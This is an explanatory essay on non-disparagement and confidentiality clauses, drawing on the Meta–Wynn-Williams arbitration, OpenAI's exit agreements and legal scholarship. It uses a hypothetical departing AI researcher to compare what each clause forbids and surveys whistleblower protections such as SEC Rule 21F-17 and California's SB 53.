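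Gowen found that Meta had "established a likelihood of success on the merits" and would suffer immediate and irreparable loss without a temporary order, as quoted in TheWrap's *Meta Moves to Block Whistleblower From Promoting Memoir Alleging Sexual Harassment*. Gowen was predicting who would win after hearing from only one party to the contract. Meta later told Fortune that an arbitrator had "already ruled" that the book broke the agreement, which overstates the temporary order. Macmillan stressed that the order did not mention the claims in the book, according to Fortune (2025).

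Wynn-Williams asked Gowen to withdraw the order, and he refused on 31 March 2025. According to her motion, he suggested that she could not hold informal discussions with legislators in the United States or Europe, because they might repeat her allegations in public. On 9 April she testified formally before a Senate subcommittee about Meta's dealings with China and its statements to Congress.

Macmillan promised to keep promoting the book, which reached number one on the *New York Times* bestseller list. Wynn-Williams could not do the interviews and tours that normally go with a bestseller. She kept speaking about artificial intelligence and internet regulation, and she says she told organisers beforehand that she could not discuss Meta or the book. In April 2026 she declined to be honoured at a gala in Los Angeles because the hosts planned to give every guest a copy of the book.

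Meta thought she was still breaking the order. In March 2026 it asked a second arbitrator, who had taken over the case, to fine her $1,500 for each alleged violation, and to make her pay its legal fees and hand over what she had earned from the events. Her lawyers say he warned her in April that she would violate the order by choosing to appear where she knew, or should have known, the book would be on sale, if her presence was likely to encourage sales. When they asked how this applied to the Hay Festival, a literary event in Wales where she was due to speak, he declined to say.

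She sat silently on stage at the festival while her fellow panellists talked. The organisers had taken the book off sale during the event, according to TechRadar's *She sat in silence as others discussed her "hostage situation"* (2026). Meta told reporters that it was entitled to ask for the order to be followed. It then sought further penalties over the event, citing press reports that the publicity had increased sales. Meta relied on her promise not to make critical comments, although she had made none at the event.

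In her lawsuit, a federal judge in California ruled on 4 September 2026 that she had waited too long to challenge the order in court and had waived her challenge by taking a full part in the arbitration for more than a year (Atkins, 2026, *Ex-Facebook Exec Must Arbitrate Memoir Publicity Fight*). She had objected to the arbitrator within a week of the order but did not sue until 15 months later. The judge did not decide whether the non-disparagement clause is valid and left that question to the arbitration, which had a full hearing scheduled for October 2026.

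### Fenster on why these agreements fail

Meta's efforts drew attention to the book, which would not have surprised the law professor Mark Fenster. In *How Reputational Nondisclosure Agreements Fail (Or, In Praise of Breach)*, Fenster (2023) studies contracts that buy silence to protect someone's reputation, which he calls reputational nondisclosure agreements. They may forbid disclosure, criticism or both, so his argument applies to many non-disparagement clauses but not to an ordinary agreement protecting a trade secret.

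A company that enforces a normal contract can hope to recover what it lost, but Fenster thinks that enforcing a non-disparagement clause may increase the harm the company was trying to avoid. People infer from the lawsuit that the company has something to hide, and they will remember what they have heard even if the company wins. Many employers therefore decide not to sue, and those who do often gain little.

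Fenster also thinks these contracts are fragile from the start. They use a single payment to settle a dispute that may have left one side hurt and angry, and the payment does not remove those feelings. They also try to control a reputation, which depends on rumour and public opinion as well as on what the signer says.

Fenster argues that breaching abusive agreements can be good. Reforming the law through legislatures and courts is slow, but if people break these agreements often enough, employers will learn that they can't rely on the silence they pay for and will stop asking for it. He considers breach the best way both to help victims and to discourage employers from using such agreements against them.

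One objection is that someone who takes the money and then speaks has been paid for a promise she broke. If many people did this, employers would pay less for silence, and employees who meant to keep their word would lose out. Fenster can accept that consequence, since he wants fewer of these agreements. A harder objection for him is that whoever breaches first bears the cost. Wynn-Williams faces claims for damages, fines and legal fees, while other former employees would enjoy any freedom that resulted.

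Her case supports his prediction only in part. Meta failed to keep the allegations from the public, and in its own request for penalties it linked higher sales to the publicity around her silence. But by her account, the clause had kept her from speaking fully in public for years before she published. It may also have deterred other people from speaking. She alleges in her complaint that Meta wants to frighten potential whistleblowers, and a former employee who watched her sit silently at Hay might well decide not to write a book.

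No one knows how often these agreements fail. According to *Blackmail and the Wrongful Non-Disclosure Agreement* (2025), the disputes that reach court are unlikely to be typical, because they involve an alleged breach and parties willing to argue about it in public. When an agreement works, outsiders don't learn what it concealed. Famous breaches therefore cannot show that these agreements usually fail, though Fenster's reasons for expecting enforcement to backfire are persuasive.

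People who want to break an agreement often need help from others, such as a reporter or a book publisher. Fenster (2025) argues in *Breach Agents* that these helpers are mostly safe from claims of tortious interference, because both the tort itself and the First Amendment limit such claims. He is less sure about helpers who acted wrongfully or published purely private information. He thinks CBS probably had less to fear in 1995 from broadcasting the Wigand interview than its general counsel believed, because the subject was plainly of public concern, though its financial dealings with Wigand would have been harder to defend.

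## The same statements tested against both clauses

Suppose a researcher has just left a frontier AI company, one that develops the most capable general-purpose AI models. She signed a confidentiality clause covering all the non-public information she learned at work and a non-disparagement clause forbidding negative statements about the company, its leaders and its products. Neither clause has exceptions, no statute protects her, and everything she wants to say is true. A statement would break the confidentiality clause if it revealed protected information, and the non-disparagement clause if it was negative about the company, its leaders or its products.

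| Statement | Does it reveal protected information? | Is it negative about the company? | Which clause forbids it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The safety team is too small", argued from public facts | No | Yes | Non-disparagement |
| An unpublished test result that embarrasses the company | Yes | Yes | Both |
| An unpublished test result that flatters the company | Yes | No | Confidentiality |
| A training method passed to a rival with praise | Yes | No | Confidentiality |
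| A signature on an open letter asking the industry to slow down | No | Depends on the letter | Usually neither, but a broad non-disparagement clause might |
| "I resigned because I lost confidence in the leadership" | Usually no | Yes | Non-disparagement |

She could argue that the safety team is too small by counting the people named on the company's published safety papers and comparing that with the number of models it has released. Anyone could do the same, so she reveals nothing confidential. She breaks the non-disparagement clause only because her conclusion is critical. If she had concluded from the same evidence that the team was big enough, she could have told anyone.

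Suppose the test results show how often an unreleased model would help a user commit fraud. Disclosing the figure breaches the confidentiality clause whether it is a flattering 1% or an embarrassing 30%, because she learned it at work and the company has not published it. Disclosing the 30% figure also breaches the non-disparagement clause.

According to Hrdy and Seaman, embarrassing facts usually don't qualify as trade secrets, because hiding them doesn't give a company the kind of advantage over competitors that the law protects. They think a contract can still cover some of these facts, since an employee who keeps quiet about them can still work for a competitor, but that a court could refuse to enforce it on public policy grounds. A company might claim a trade secret anyway. Graves and Katyal (2021), in *From Trade Secrecy to Seclusion*, argue that trade secret law is increasingly used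 for "open-ended concealment".

Passing the training method to a rival breaches the confidentiality clause, and her praise for it makes no difference.

The open letter is harder to classify. If it asks every AI company to slow down and gives only public reasons, she reveals no secrets and singles out no company. Much then depends on the wording of her non-disparagement clause. *Supporting Fair Competition by Reining in Non-Disclosure Agreements* (Arnow-Richman, Carlson and colleagues, 2022) quotes a clause from TaskRabbit, whose app lets people hire help with odd jobs. It forbade employees to disparage the company "in any manner likely to be harmful" to it. Under that wording, she could argue that a request to a whole industry disparages no particular company. Her argument would be weaker under a clause like Facebook's, which also banned "detrimental" comments, because a slowdown could cost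 her old employer money.

In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, asking for freedom to raise concerns about risk. They accused no company by name, but they wrote that AI companies have "strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight", and seven signed with their names and the companies they had worked for. An employer with a broad non-disparagement clause could call that disparagement. The other six, all current or former OpenAI employees, signed anonymously. Some signers feared retaliation, and current employees may have reason to fear it whatever their contracts contain.

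The remark about resigning is negative, but it describes the researcher's own judgement and reveals no plan, figure or event. If she added that she lost confidence when the chief executive overruled the testers in May, she would also disclose an internal decision and so break both clauses.

### Confidentiality clauses that cover everything

Arnow-Richman and colleagues report that the Weinstein Company, Harvey Weinstein's film business, made employees promise not to disclose "any confidential, private, and/or non-public information" they obtained there about the "personal, social, or business activities" of the company and its executives. As written, the clause barred an assistant who saw an executive mistreat somebody from repeating what she saw, because it was non-public information about his activities. The clause did not mention criticism, so she could still have told people that his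 films were bad.

In *My Perspective On "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence"*, William Saunders, a former OpenAI researcher who signed the 2024 letter, gives the example of a company where people openly tell each other that they do not care whether its AI systems make fair decisions. An employee who repeated this outside the company would reveal nothing about how the technology works and nothing a competitor could use. But she would still break her promise of confidentiality if "confidential information" means anything non-public.

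Another former OpenAI employee, who had moved to METR, an organisation that tests AI models, thought confidentiality was the larger restriction in practice. In a comment on *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a 2024 forum post about the company's exit agreements, they argued that a non-disclosure agreement already forbids any criticism based on what an employee observed internally, so the non-disparagement clause matters only for criticism based on public information. The commenter had signed the OpenAI agreement and assumed that it did not cover reasonable, factual criticism.

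This is one person's account, and the same comment gives other reasons for silence: AI companies can become less willing to collaborate with a critic or make life harder for the critic's former colleagues, and researchers may prefer to be neutral experts rather than campaigners. The legal point is right if the confidentiality clause is as broad as the commenter assumed. Some contracts restrict disclosure to even more people. According to Fortune (2023), a law firm complained to the US Securities and Exchange Commission that Electronic Arts, Block and an Apple subcontractor had banned employees from sharing confidential information with any outsider, with no exception for regulators.

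A clause covering all information mostly burdens critics, even though it forbids good news as well as bad and so looks more even-handed than a ban on criticism. The company can waive the clause when it likes the result. If the fraud test goes well, the company can publish the figure or let the researcher post it, and if the test goes badly, it can hold her to her promise. The company also has little reason to sue a former employee who leaks a flattering result.

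Saunders describes a company that tells employees to post candidly about their safety work every month, then quietly reprimands those who post anything negative. The company could do this without a non-disparagement clause. He thinks such a policy also makes the praise less credible, because outsiders have no reason to believe employees who are only allowed to say nice things.

### Criticism without the evidence

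Suppose the company cancels the researcher's non-disparagement clause but not her confidentiality clause. She tells a journalist that the company releases models before it has finished testing them. The journalist asks which models, and what the tests found, but she cannot answer or show him an email without disclosing internal information. The company replies that her claim is unfounded and publishes some favourable results, and she cannot point out which results are missing.

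Her opinion is still worth something because readers know where she worked, but they cannot tell whether she saw a serious failure or lost an ordinary argument about a deadline. A careful editor may decide not to print an accusation that nobody can check.

She also takes a greater legal risk. When a critic gives the facts behind her opinion, readers can judge it for themselves, but if she withholds them, she may seem to imply that she knows something worse, and the company could sue her for defamation over that implication. She should win if the implication is true, but she may have to go through a lawsuit first.

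Someone who has seen the evidence could vouch for the researcher. Saunders proposes an independent organisation that would hear employees' concerns and keep the details confidential. It could then tell the public that several people had raised concerns and that it thought the company was behaving irresponsibly. This would help only if the organisation had a reputation for good judgement, since the public would be taking its word instead of the researcher's.

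The METR commenter liked another idea, in which a company marks certain public statements as especially reliable and lets employees anonymously attach caveats or contradictions that anyone can see. An AI company might mark its promise to pause development at a certain level of capability until it had particular safeguards. If an employee disputed the promise, readers would learn that, though perhaps not the reason. The company would have to agree to the scheme, and one with something to hide could mark fewer statements.

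### Secrets revealed by implication

Even a short contradiction can disclose a secret. If the company announces that its new model passed every safety test and the researcher replies "That isn't true", she has revealed an unpublished result, that the model failed at least one test, even though she gave no figure and didn't name the test.

A critic may reveal a company's secrets without meaning to. If she complains that the company is "wasting its computers on the wrong training method", a rival that knows the field may be able to work out which method she means. If she objects that three people cannot test the model due in March, she reveals the size of the team and a release date. She could leave out both facts and say only that testing is rushed, but then nobody could check her claim.

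This problem can even affect the first statement in the table. Suppose she estimates from published papers that the safety team has twelve members, and she knows from her job that the number is correct. Her estimate may work as confirmation, unlike an outsider's guess, especially if she mentions that she used to work there. Hrdy and Seaman think a contract can sometimes protect non-public information that an outsider could have worked out, provided the employee learned it in confidence. On that view, the company could argue that she disclosed its staffing. She could answer that she used only the papers, and either side would struggle to prove which source she relied on.

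A clause that listed the protected subjects would help her avoid such accidents. If it covered training methods and release dates but not staffing, she would know she could discuss the size of the team. When it covers everything, she has to guess what each listener might infer, so it is safest for her not to comment.

### Agreements that are themselves secret

Some contracts also forbid employees to reveal the contract's own terms. Hrdy and Seaman cite an employment agreement at Syneron that counted "the terms of this Agreement" as proprietary information. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* quotes OpenAI's exit agreement, which required signers to keep its terms and any settlement amount confidential "now and forever".

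Kelsey Piper, the journalist whose reporting exposed OpenAI's agreement, wrote in a passage reposted by the blogger Simon Willison that even acknowledging that the NDA existed would violate it. By "NDA" she meant a document containing both kinds of clause. The promise quoted in the forum post covers the agreement's terms, so a former employee could perhaps have admitted to signing something without breaking it. But admitting to a promise not to criticise OpenAI would have disclosed one of the terms.

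"I can't discuss the company because I signed a non-disparagement clause" reveals protected information and need not be negative, so by the table's two questions the secrecy term that forbids it is a confidentiality clause, even though the secret it protects is the ban on criticism. The term stops the researcher from explaining her silence to a journalist, so outsiders may assume she has no complaints. It also prevents her from warning former colleagues about what the company will ask them to sign. If she later takes a job assessing AI companies for a government, she cannot tell her new employer she has promised not to criticise one of them.

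The audience at the Hay Festival could understand why Sarah Wynn-Williams sat silently on stage, because the order against her was public. If the researcher stayed silent on the same stage to obey a secrecy term, the audience would not know why.

To get round this, the forum post invited former OpenAI employees who were free to criticise the company to say so publicly, so that the silence of the others would become more noticeable. The idea came from "warrant canaries", statements on some companies' websites that they have never received a secret government demand for customer data. A company that receives such a demand removes the statement, and readers can infer why.

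The weakness is that people who are free to speak may stay quiet for other reasons. By the post's count, only five former employees had publicly reported that OpenAI had released them. Piper replied in the comments that she was confident the company had released most former employees and that few had wanted to announce it. Another commenter had stayed quiet because OpenAI had released them from the non-disparagement clause but not, apparently, from the promise to keep it secret, so announcing the release would have revealed that the clause had existed. The commenter wrote to the company's human resources department and got permission to talk about it.

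### What removing one clause would free

In May 2024 OpenAI announced that it would drop non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit paperwork and release former employees from existing ones, except where both sides had made the promise. Its statement, as NBC Los Angeles reported it, did not mention confidentiality. At least one release email lifted only the bans on disparagement and on soliciting staff or customers, though other emails indicated that OpenAI did not intend to enforce the agreement at all.

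If the imaginary company made the same change, the researcher could argue from public facts that its safety team was too small, explain why she had resigned, and sign the open letter without worrying about its tone. She still could not publish the embarrassing test result, which customers and regulators would probably most want to hear. If the company instead cancelled the confidentiality clause and kept the ban on criticism, she could publish the flattering result but not the embarrassing one, and trade secret law would still stop her from giving the training method to a rival.

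The two clauses still differ in what triggers them and what they protect, but how much they overlap depends mainly on how broad the confidentiality clause is. If the researcher's confidentiality clause covered only trade secrets and other people's private details, she could probably publish the bad test result if the ban on criticism were cancelled, as long as the result didn't reveal how the model worked.

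*A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* asks companies to stop banning criticism about risk and to let employees raise such concerns publicly, as long as trade secrets and other intellectual property stay protected.

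## The case that banning criticism is harder to justify than protecting secrets

The case against bans on criticism applies to any employer, whatever it makes or sells. It has four premises:

1. An employer that restricts speech by contract should have a legitimate interest in doing so that other law does not already protect.
2. A confidentiality clause protects information whose value depends on secrecy. Defamation law already covers false attacks, so a non-disparagement clause mainly adds a ban on true statements and honest opinions.
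3. The people who would have heard the employee lose information, although they never agreed to the contract.
4. Because the ban removes only negative statements, it leaves those people with too good an opinion of the employer.

If these are right, an employer needs a stronger reason to ban criticism than to protect its secrets.

### Whether an employer needs a reason at all

Contracts routinely create duties that people would not otherwise have. In Garfield's example, nobody has to deliver 100 pounds of cotton until they promise to, and a court that enforces the promise does not ask why the buyer wants the cotton. A defender of freedom of contract would say that courts should treat a promise of silence the same way, and not ask for the company's reasons if the employee agreed and the company paid.

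American law starts close to that view. Section 178 of the Restatement (Second) of Contracts, a summary of contract law that courts often follow, lets a court refuse to enforce a term on public policy grounds if legislation makes the term unenforceable. Otherwise, the interest in enforcing it must be "clearly outweighed", so the employer wins a close case. The employer does not have to begin by explaining why it wants silence, because it can always point to the general benefit of letting people rely on promises and to the unfairness of letting an employee keep the payment after she breaks her promise.

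Judges have little guidance on what counts against enforcement. They may draw public policy from statutes, earlier cases or their own sense of the public welfare, and an English court in 1824 called public policy "a very unruly horse". Garfield proposes a more predictable version of the test. Judges should compare the confidentiality interest, meaning all the public and private reasons for enforcing the promise, with the disclosure interest, meaning the public's interest in people speaking without fear of a contract claim. They should refuse to enforce the promise if the disclosure interest clearly outweighs the confidentiality interest. Garfield would have them look to other laws in which legislators or courts have already chosen between secrecy and openness for the public's sake, because the people who sign a contract are bargaining for themselves and have no reason to make that choice.

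He builds the test from two extreme cases. One is a promise to keep a trade secret, which courts should enforce because many other laws protect trade secrets even without a contract. Judges can order the parties to a lawsuit to keep trade secrets confidential, many states let witnesses refuse to testify about them, and the Freedom of Information Act exempts them from the records the federal government must release.

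A promise to conceal a crime is at the other extreme. Most states make it an offence, called compounding, to take money for not reporting a crime. Without payment, it is generally legal to say nothing about a crime, and even to promise a friend that you will stay silent.

Trade secrets also show a flaw in the first premise. Read strictly, it would mean that an employer could not justify asking for a confidentiality clause to protect trade secrets, because the law already protects them. Yet such a clause is useful because it spares the employer from proving that the employee owed it a duty of secrecy. A better version of the premise is that a contract may reinforce a balance that lawmakers have struck for the public's benefit, but an employer needs a strong reason to upset that balance. A clause limited to trade secrets easily meets this standard, but a ban on criticism is harder to defend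 because defamation law leaves people free to make damaging statements that are true.

### What a ban on criticism protects

Garfield asks whether a television station could buy an employee's promise not to comment on how vapid its programmes are, or whether a car maker could buy silence about the poor quality of cars built on Fridays. He finds that employment law and defamation law suggest opposite answers. Employment law often lets a company dismiss a disloyal critic, which implies that the company has a legitimate interest in stopping criticism. In 1953, for example, the Supreme Court held that a television station had not committed an unfair labour practice by firing employees who publicly complained about the quality of its programming. Under defamation law, a company has a legitimate interest only in stopping false criticism.

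He considers defamation law a better guide than dismissal law and concludes that a court following it would probably refuse to enforce a non-disparagement clause. An employer that sues on the clause wants a court to punish speech, as a defamation claimant does, whereas dismissal law only lets the employer stop employing someone it no longer trusts. The argument is especially persuasive for former employees, whose loyalty the company no longer needs. The company can usually dismiss a disloyal current employee without any clause.

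Secrets and reputations lose their value for different reasons, even if they are equally valuable to a company and equally easy to destroy. A rival that copies a secret process takes the benefit of the company's own work. A true and unwelcome fact can also reduce sales, but those sales depended on customers not knowing it. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court considered what would happen if the release of a company's data revealed that its pesticide had harmful side effects. It said that any fall in profits would come from "a decrease in the value of the pesticide to consumers", not from the loss of a trade secret.

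This answer works less well for opinions. If a former employee sincerely but wrongly tells people that her old company is badly run, the customers who leave are not correcting a mistake. A non-disparagement clause would forbid her criticism, but it would also forbid that of a colleague whose equally harsh opinion is right, and the company decides which of them to sue.

Defamation law does little about true statements that mislead by omission, but an employer could deal with them by asking employees not to make statements they know will mislead. An employee could not then write that half her team had left within a year without mentioning that most of them had retired, but she could still describe a team that really was failing. An employer that insists on banning all criticism is also seeking protection from fair criticism.

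Privacy is a better reason, but the right to it belongs to people, not corporations. American tort law sometimes makes people pay damages for publicising true but highly offensive facts about someone's private life, unless the public has a legitimate interest in them. Garfield therefore thinks that courts may enforce a celebrity's contract with a personal secretary. By contrast, in *Pansy v. Borough of Stroudsburg* (1994), a case about secret settlements, a federal appeals court said that judges should not order secrecy just to spare a business embarrassment, since a business presumably measures its well-being in money. An employer may reasonably want to keep its managers' medical records or family troubles private. A confidentiality clause limited to personal information would do that without stopping anyone from calling the managers incompetent.

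### The listeners who never agreed

Someone may still have grounds to complain about a non-disparagement clause even when the employee freely agreed to sell her own speech, with a lawyer's advice and for a large payment.

But other people also have an interest in what an employee is free to say. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon's 1979 essay *Freedom of Expression and Categories of Expression* distinguishes the interests of speakers from those of audiences. Speakers want to be able to bring something to other people's attention, while audiences want a good environment for forming their own beliefs and desires, which depends on what others are free to tell them. An employee can give up her own interest as a speaker in return for money, but she cannot give up her audience's interest because it does not belong to her.

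Gordon makes a similar point in *Silence for Sale*, the part of his dissertation that deals with contracts. People usually defend free speech as a means to individual agency, democracy or truth, and he argues that NDAs can damage all three. They stop speakers from expressing what they think and deprive listeners of information they could have used to make decisions, including how to vote. He also objects to the common reply that the speaker has waived her rights, because it assumes that freedom of contract should prevail over freedom of speech, which is the point in dispute.

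Both parties to a contract can be content with a promise that harms someone else. In the 1990s U.S. Healthcare, a health plan company, made doctors promise to say nothing that "undermines or could undermine the confidence" of its patients or the public in the company. David Himmelstein, a Harvard professor who had been affiliated with the company, co-wrote an editorial in December 1995 complaining that the clause stopped doctors from telling patients about the financial incentives the company gave them. As Garfield points out, a doctor who was otherwise happy with the contract had little reason to fight the clause, because most of the harm fell on her patients. The company dropped the clause once it became public, and by September 1996 sixteen states had banned gag clauses in health plans' contracts with doctors.

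In *Hushing Contracts*, Hoffman and Lampmann argue that courts should judge agreements by the harm they do to outsiders, rather than by whether the parties really consented. They write about agreements that conceal sexual misconduct, such as the December 2016 settlement between USA Gymnastics and the Olympic gymnast McKayla Maroney, who had sued it for enabling the doctor Larry Nassar to abuse her. She had to stay silent about the abuse or pay $125,000, until a public outcry led the organisation to abandon the term. Hila Keren's review of the article in Jotwell, an online law journal, lists the harms to others: abusers stay in place, would-be harassers learn that management will protect them, and the organisation does less to prevent abuse. Hoffman and Lampmann think courts should generally refuse to enforce such agreements, even if both sides bargained as equals and had time to reflect.

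How far this reasoning extends beyond sexual misconduct is unclear. Almost every contract affects outsiders. A restaurant that hires the best cook in town disappoints its rivals' customers, but nobody thinks that voids the cook's contract. To justify voiding a contract, the harm to outsiders would have to be serious and come from the silence itself. Silence about an abuser meets that standard, but silence about dull television programmes probably does not.

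Listeners also have no general right to hear what employees think, and someone who keeps her opinions to herself usually wrongs nobody. But a court that refused to enforce a non-disparagement clause would only be declining to punish her if she spoke, not forcing her to speak.

Outsiders also lose information when an employer protects a trade secret, so their interests count against both kinds of clause. Garfield mentions the violin maker Stradivari, who died without revealing his methods. Other makers lost the chance to copy them, but musicians could still play his violins and tell each other whether they were good. A ban on criticism removes the kind of information that buyers need to make that judgement.

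### What silence is worth to employees

If courts stopped enforcing promises of silence, some employees would lose money. Suppose a woman would probably win $40,000 in a claim for unpaid wages, and the company offers her $70,000 to settle and promise never to criticise it. If that promise were unenforceable, the company might not offer the extra $30,000, or might make no offer at all. Gordon quotes the law professor Jeannie Suk Gersen, who warned that without enforceable secrecy many powerful people would rather take their chances in court or in the press. Another professor, Arthur Miller, argued that the courts could not cope with the extra trials.

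Gordon accepts that some victims of sexual misconduct would get less compensation, but he thinks secrecy's harm to everyone else outweighs this. Another problem with relying on the price is that a high price for silence may mean the public has a lot to lose. A company will pay most to suppress the criticism that would cost it most, and if that criticism is true, it is often what customers and future employees most need to hear.

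The argument from settlement is strongest when an employee has a claim to settle. Under the Model Penal Code, which has influenced the law on compounding in most states, a victim who agrees not to report a crime has a defence if she takes no more than she believes she is owed for the harm. A bystander who takes money for the same promise has no such defence, because he gives up no claim of his own and is paid only for his silence. An employee who promises on being hired not to criticise the company is closer to the bystander.

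Even for settlements, the judges in *Pansy* would not accept a general wish to encourage them as a reason for a secrecy order. They wanted to know why a particular case could not settle without secrecy. They were discussing court orders, which are enforced by punishing contempt, and they said the parties could still make a private agreement and sue on it. Garfield doubts that the difference between an order and an agreement should matter much, since a court that enforces the agreement also uses its power to keep somebody quiet.

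A court that refuses to enforce a promise of silence must also decide what happens to the money paid for it. Garfield notes that the court could let the person who made the promise keep the payment or order her to return it. A refund is fairer to the employer, but an employee who has already spent her severance pay might stay silent because she could not afford to give it back.

### What people conclude from silence

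An example with invented numbers shows how a ban on criticism can mislead people. A job-seeker initially thinks there is a 50% chance that a firm she is considering is careless about safety. A person who leaves a careless firm has a 60% chance of criticising it publicly, and a person who leaves a careful firm has a 10% chance. Five people have left this firm, each deciding independently whether to criticise it, and none has done so.

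If they were all free to speak, their silence is strong evidence. The probability that all five would stay silent is 0.4⁵, or about 0.010, if the firm is careless, and 0.9⁵, or about 0.590, if it is careful. Bayes' rule, which gives the probability of an explanation after new evidence, yields:

0.010 ÷ (0.010 + 0.590) ≈ 1.7%

If all five had signed a non-disparagement clause and obeyed it, they would have been silent whether the firm was careless or careful. Their silence would then be no evidence, and the probability should stay at 50%. A job-seeker who does not know about the clause will still arrive at 1.7%, so she is badly misled even though nobody has told her anything false.

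If she finds out about the clause, she loses the false reassurance but still lacks the missing information. A careful firm also loses, because it can no longer cite its former employees' silence as evidence in its favour. If she only suspects a clause, and thinks it equally likely that all five are bound or that all five are free, she should put the probability that the firm is careless at about 39%. These figures assume that careful and careless firms use such clauses equally often. If careless firms used them twice as often, discovering the clause would itself raise the probability from 50% to 67%.

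The effect is smaller if the five did not decide independently. If they had all copied one colleague, their silence would count only once, and the probability would fall only to about 31%, rather than to 1.7%.

A job-seeker can allow for bias in what former employees say. An employer might object that people with grudges speak up more than people who were happy, which would make criticism weaker evidence. With the original numbers, a single criticism would raise the probability of carelessness from 50% to 86%. If grudges were so common that people criticised even careful firms with probability 0.4, the same criticism would raise it only to 60%. But if a clause silences former employees, she cannot work out what they would have said.

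The example so far has ignored praise. Suppose each person who leaves a careless firm criticises it with probability 0.6, praises it with probability 0.1 and otherwise says nothing. For a careful firm, the probability of criticism is 0.1 and the probability of praise is 0.6. Of five people who have left, four want to criticise the firm and one wants to praise it. The table shows what a job-seeker concludes if they assume that everyone is free to speak.

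| What the contract allows | What she hears | Her probability that the firm is careless |
|---|---|---|
| Praise and criticism | One person praises it, four criticise it | 99.5% |
| Praise only | One person praises it, four say nothing | 14% |
| Neither | All five say nothing | 50% |

Complete silence leaves her as uncertain as she was at the start. The ban on criticism leaves her fairly confident of the wrong answer.

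A confidentiality clause resembles the bottom row only if the employer applies it evenly. If the employer waives it for good news, the clause has the effect shown in the middle row.

### When the secret matters more than the criticism

A confidentiality clause can hide graver facts than a ban on criticism does, as with the imaginary researcher's embarrassing test result. In *Lachman v. Sperry-Sun* (1972), an oil and gas company hired surveyors to examine its well and made them promise not to tell outsiders what they found. The survey showed that the well was taking oil from neighbouring land. The surveyors' employees told the neighbours, and the company sued for breach of confidentiality.

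The court refused to enforce the promise. Earlier cases had dealt with contracts to conceal crimes. The company might not have committed a crime, but the judges reasoned that the neighbours' injury could be the same whether or not it had. Garfield thinks this is about the right balance for employees too. He argues that an employer may be able to dismiss an employee who reveals that it has wronged another person, but should not be able to sue her for it.

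Cases are harder when a dangerous fact also has commercial value as a secret. Federal law requires the makers of drugs and pesticides to carry out costly safety studies. A competitor that obtained a study could avoid paying to repeat it, so the study may qualify as a trade secret even if it shows that the product is harmful. Garfield accepts that the employer has a stronger claim to secrecy here and says the outcome depends on the facts of each case. He cites McGarity and Shapiro, who proposed publishing such studies but forbidding competitors to use them in their own applications to the government. That would protect the company's investment without keeping the danger secret.

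These examples show that a confidentiality clause can do more harm than a non-disparagement clause, but not that it is harder to justify. A confidentiality clause that exempts wrongdoing and serious danger can still protect manufacturing processes, prices and customers' records, but a non-disparagement clause that exempts true statements and honest opinions forbids little that defamation law doesn't already forbid. Garfield similarly argues that businesses need to be able to share trade secrets safely, but he does not think legitimate business depends on suppressing embarrassing or disparaging information.

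### Whether courts would accept the argument

In 1998, Garfield predicted what judges would do if they followed his reasoning, but most have not followed it. Two decades later, Gordon found that courts refused to enforce NDAs only if the NDAs concealed crimes or torts, and enforced even those if they were part of a settlement. He wrote that "contract almost always wins" when freedom of speech conflicts with freedom of contract.

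Judges could change this with powers they already have. Gordon notes that American courts refused for about a century to enforce bets on elections because they thought such contracts could corrupt voting. He would use similar reasoning to void agreements that hide a candidate's alleged affairs from voters. In England, the Law Commission, an official law reform body, recommended in 1981 that courts weigh the public interest before enforcing contractual duties of confidence. Parliament did not adopt its scheme, but Garfield found that English courts had applied a public interest defence to such contracts anyway.

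In many disputes, including the one between Meta and Sarah Wynn-Williams, an arbitrator rather than a judge decides whether the clause is valid. In her Jotwell review, Keren calls this one of the most serious problems with relying on public policy, because employers and other powerful parties increasingly require arbitration. She suggests courts should also refuse to enforce arbitration clauses that help silence people.

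## Laws that protect reports to the authorities

Legislators usually leave gag clauses in force but exempt what an employee says to certain people, typically a regulator, the police or a manager who could fix the problem. Under such a law, an engineer who has promised never to criticise her employer can tell a regulator that it hid a defect, and her employer cannot use the promise to justify punishing her. She would usually break her contract by telling a newspaper the same thing.

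| Law | Who may speak | To whom | About what | Can a contract remove the protection? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEC Rule 21F-17(a), United States | Any individual | Staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission | Possible breaches of securities law | No |
| Trade secret immunity, United States | Any individual | Officials or a lawyer, in confidence; a court, under seal | Suspected breaches of any law | The statute does not say |
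| Section 43J, United Kingdom | Workers, including former ones | The employer, a lawyer, certain regulators; others on strict conditions | Crimes, breaches of legal duties, dangers to health, safety or the environment | No |
| SB 53, California | Employees of frontier developers who work on the gravest risks | The state Attorney General, federal authorities, people in the company who can act | Catastrophic dangers and breaches of SB 53 | No |
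| AI Whistleblower Protection Act, United States (not yet law) | Current and former employees and contractors | Regulators, law enforcement, Congress, people in the company who can act | AI-related breaches of federal law, neglected dangers, weak security | No |
| EU whistleblower directive, as applied to the AI Act | Workers, contractors, job applicants, shareholders and others | The employer, public authorities; the public on certain conditions | Breaches of the AI Act | No |

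### What counts as impeding a report to the SEC

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) regulates American financial markets. In 2010, after the financial crisis, Congress required it to pay people who report breaches of securities law, and Rule 21F-17 took effect in August 2011 as part of that programme. The rule's first paragraph forbids anyone to "impede" a person from telling the SEC's staff directly about a possible breach, including by enforcing a confidentiality agreement or threatening to enforce one.

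The prohibition begins with the words "no person", so it isn't limited to companies listed on a stock exchange. In 2023 the SEC settled charges against Monolith Resources, a privately held technology company, over its separation agreements. A private AI company that raises money from investors could face the same charge. The rule also protects any "individual", so the SEC can apply it to contracts with customers and consultants as well as employees.

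The SEC treats putting a restrictive clause in a contract as impeding reports, because enforcing an agreement is only one example of impeding. It first did so in April 2015 against KBR, an engineering contractor. KBR had asked witnesses in its internal investigations to sign a statement that they could lose their jobs if they discussed the interview without the legal department's approval. The SEC did not know of any witness who had stayed silent because of the statement, or of any attempt to enforce it, but KBR paid $130,000 to settle.

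The SEC doesn't have to identify a victim because someone who reads the statement and decides not to call the SEC leaves no evidence of this chilling effect. If the SEC had to find that person first, it could punish only the clauses that had failed to keep somebody quiet. The drawback is that a company can pay a penalty for wording that did no harm.

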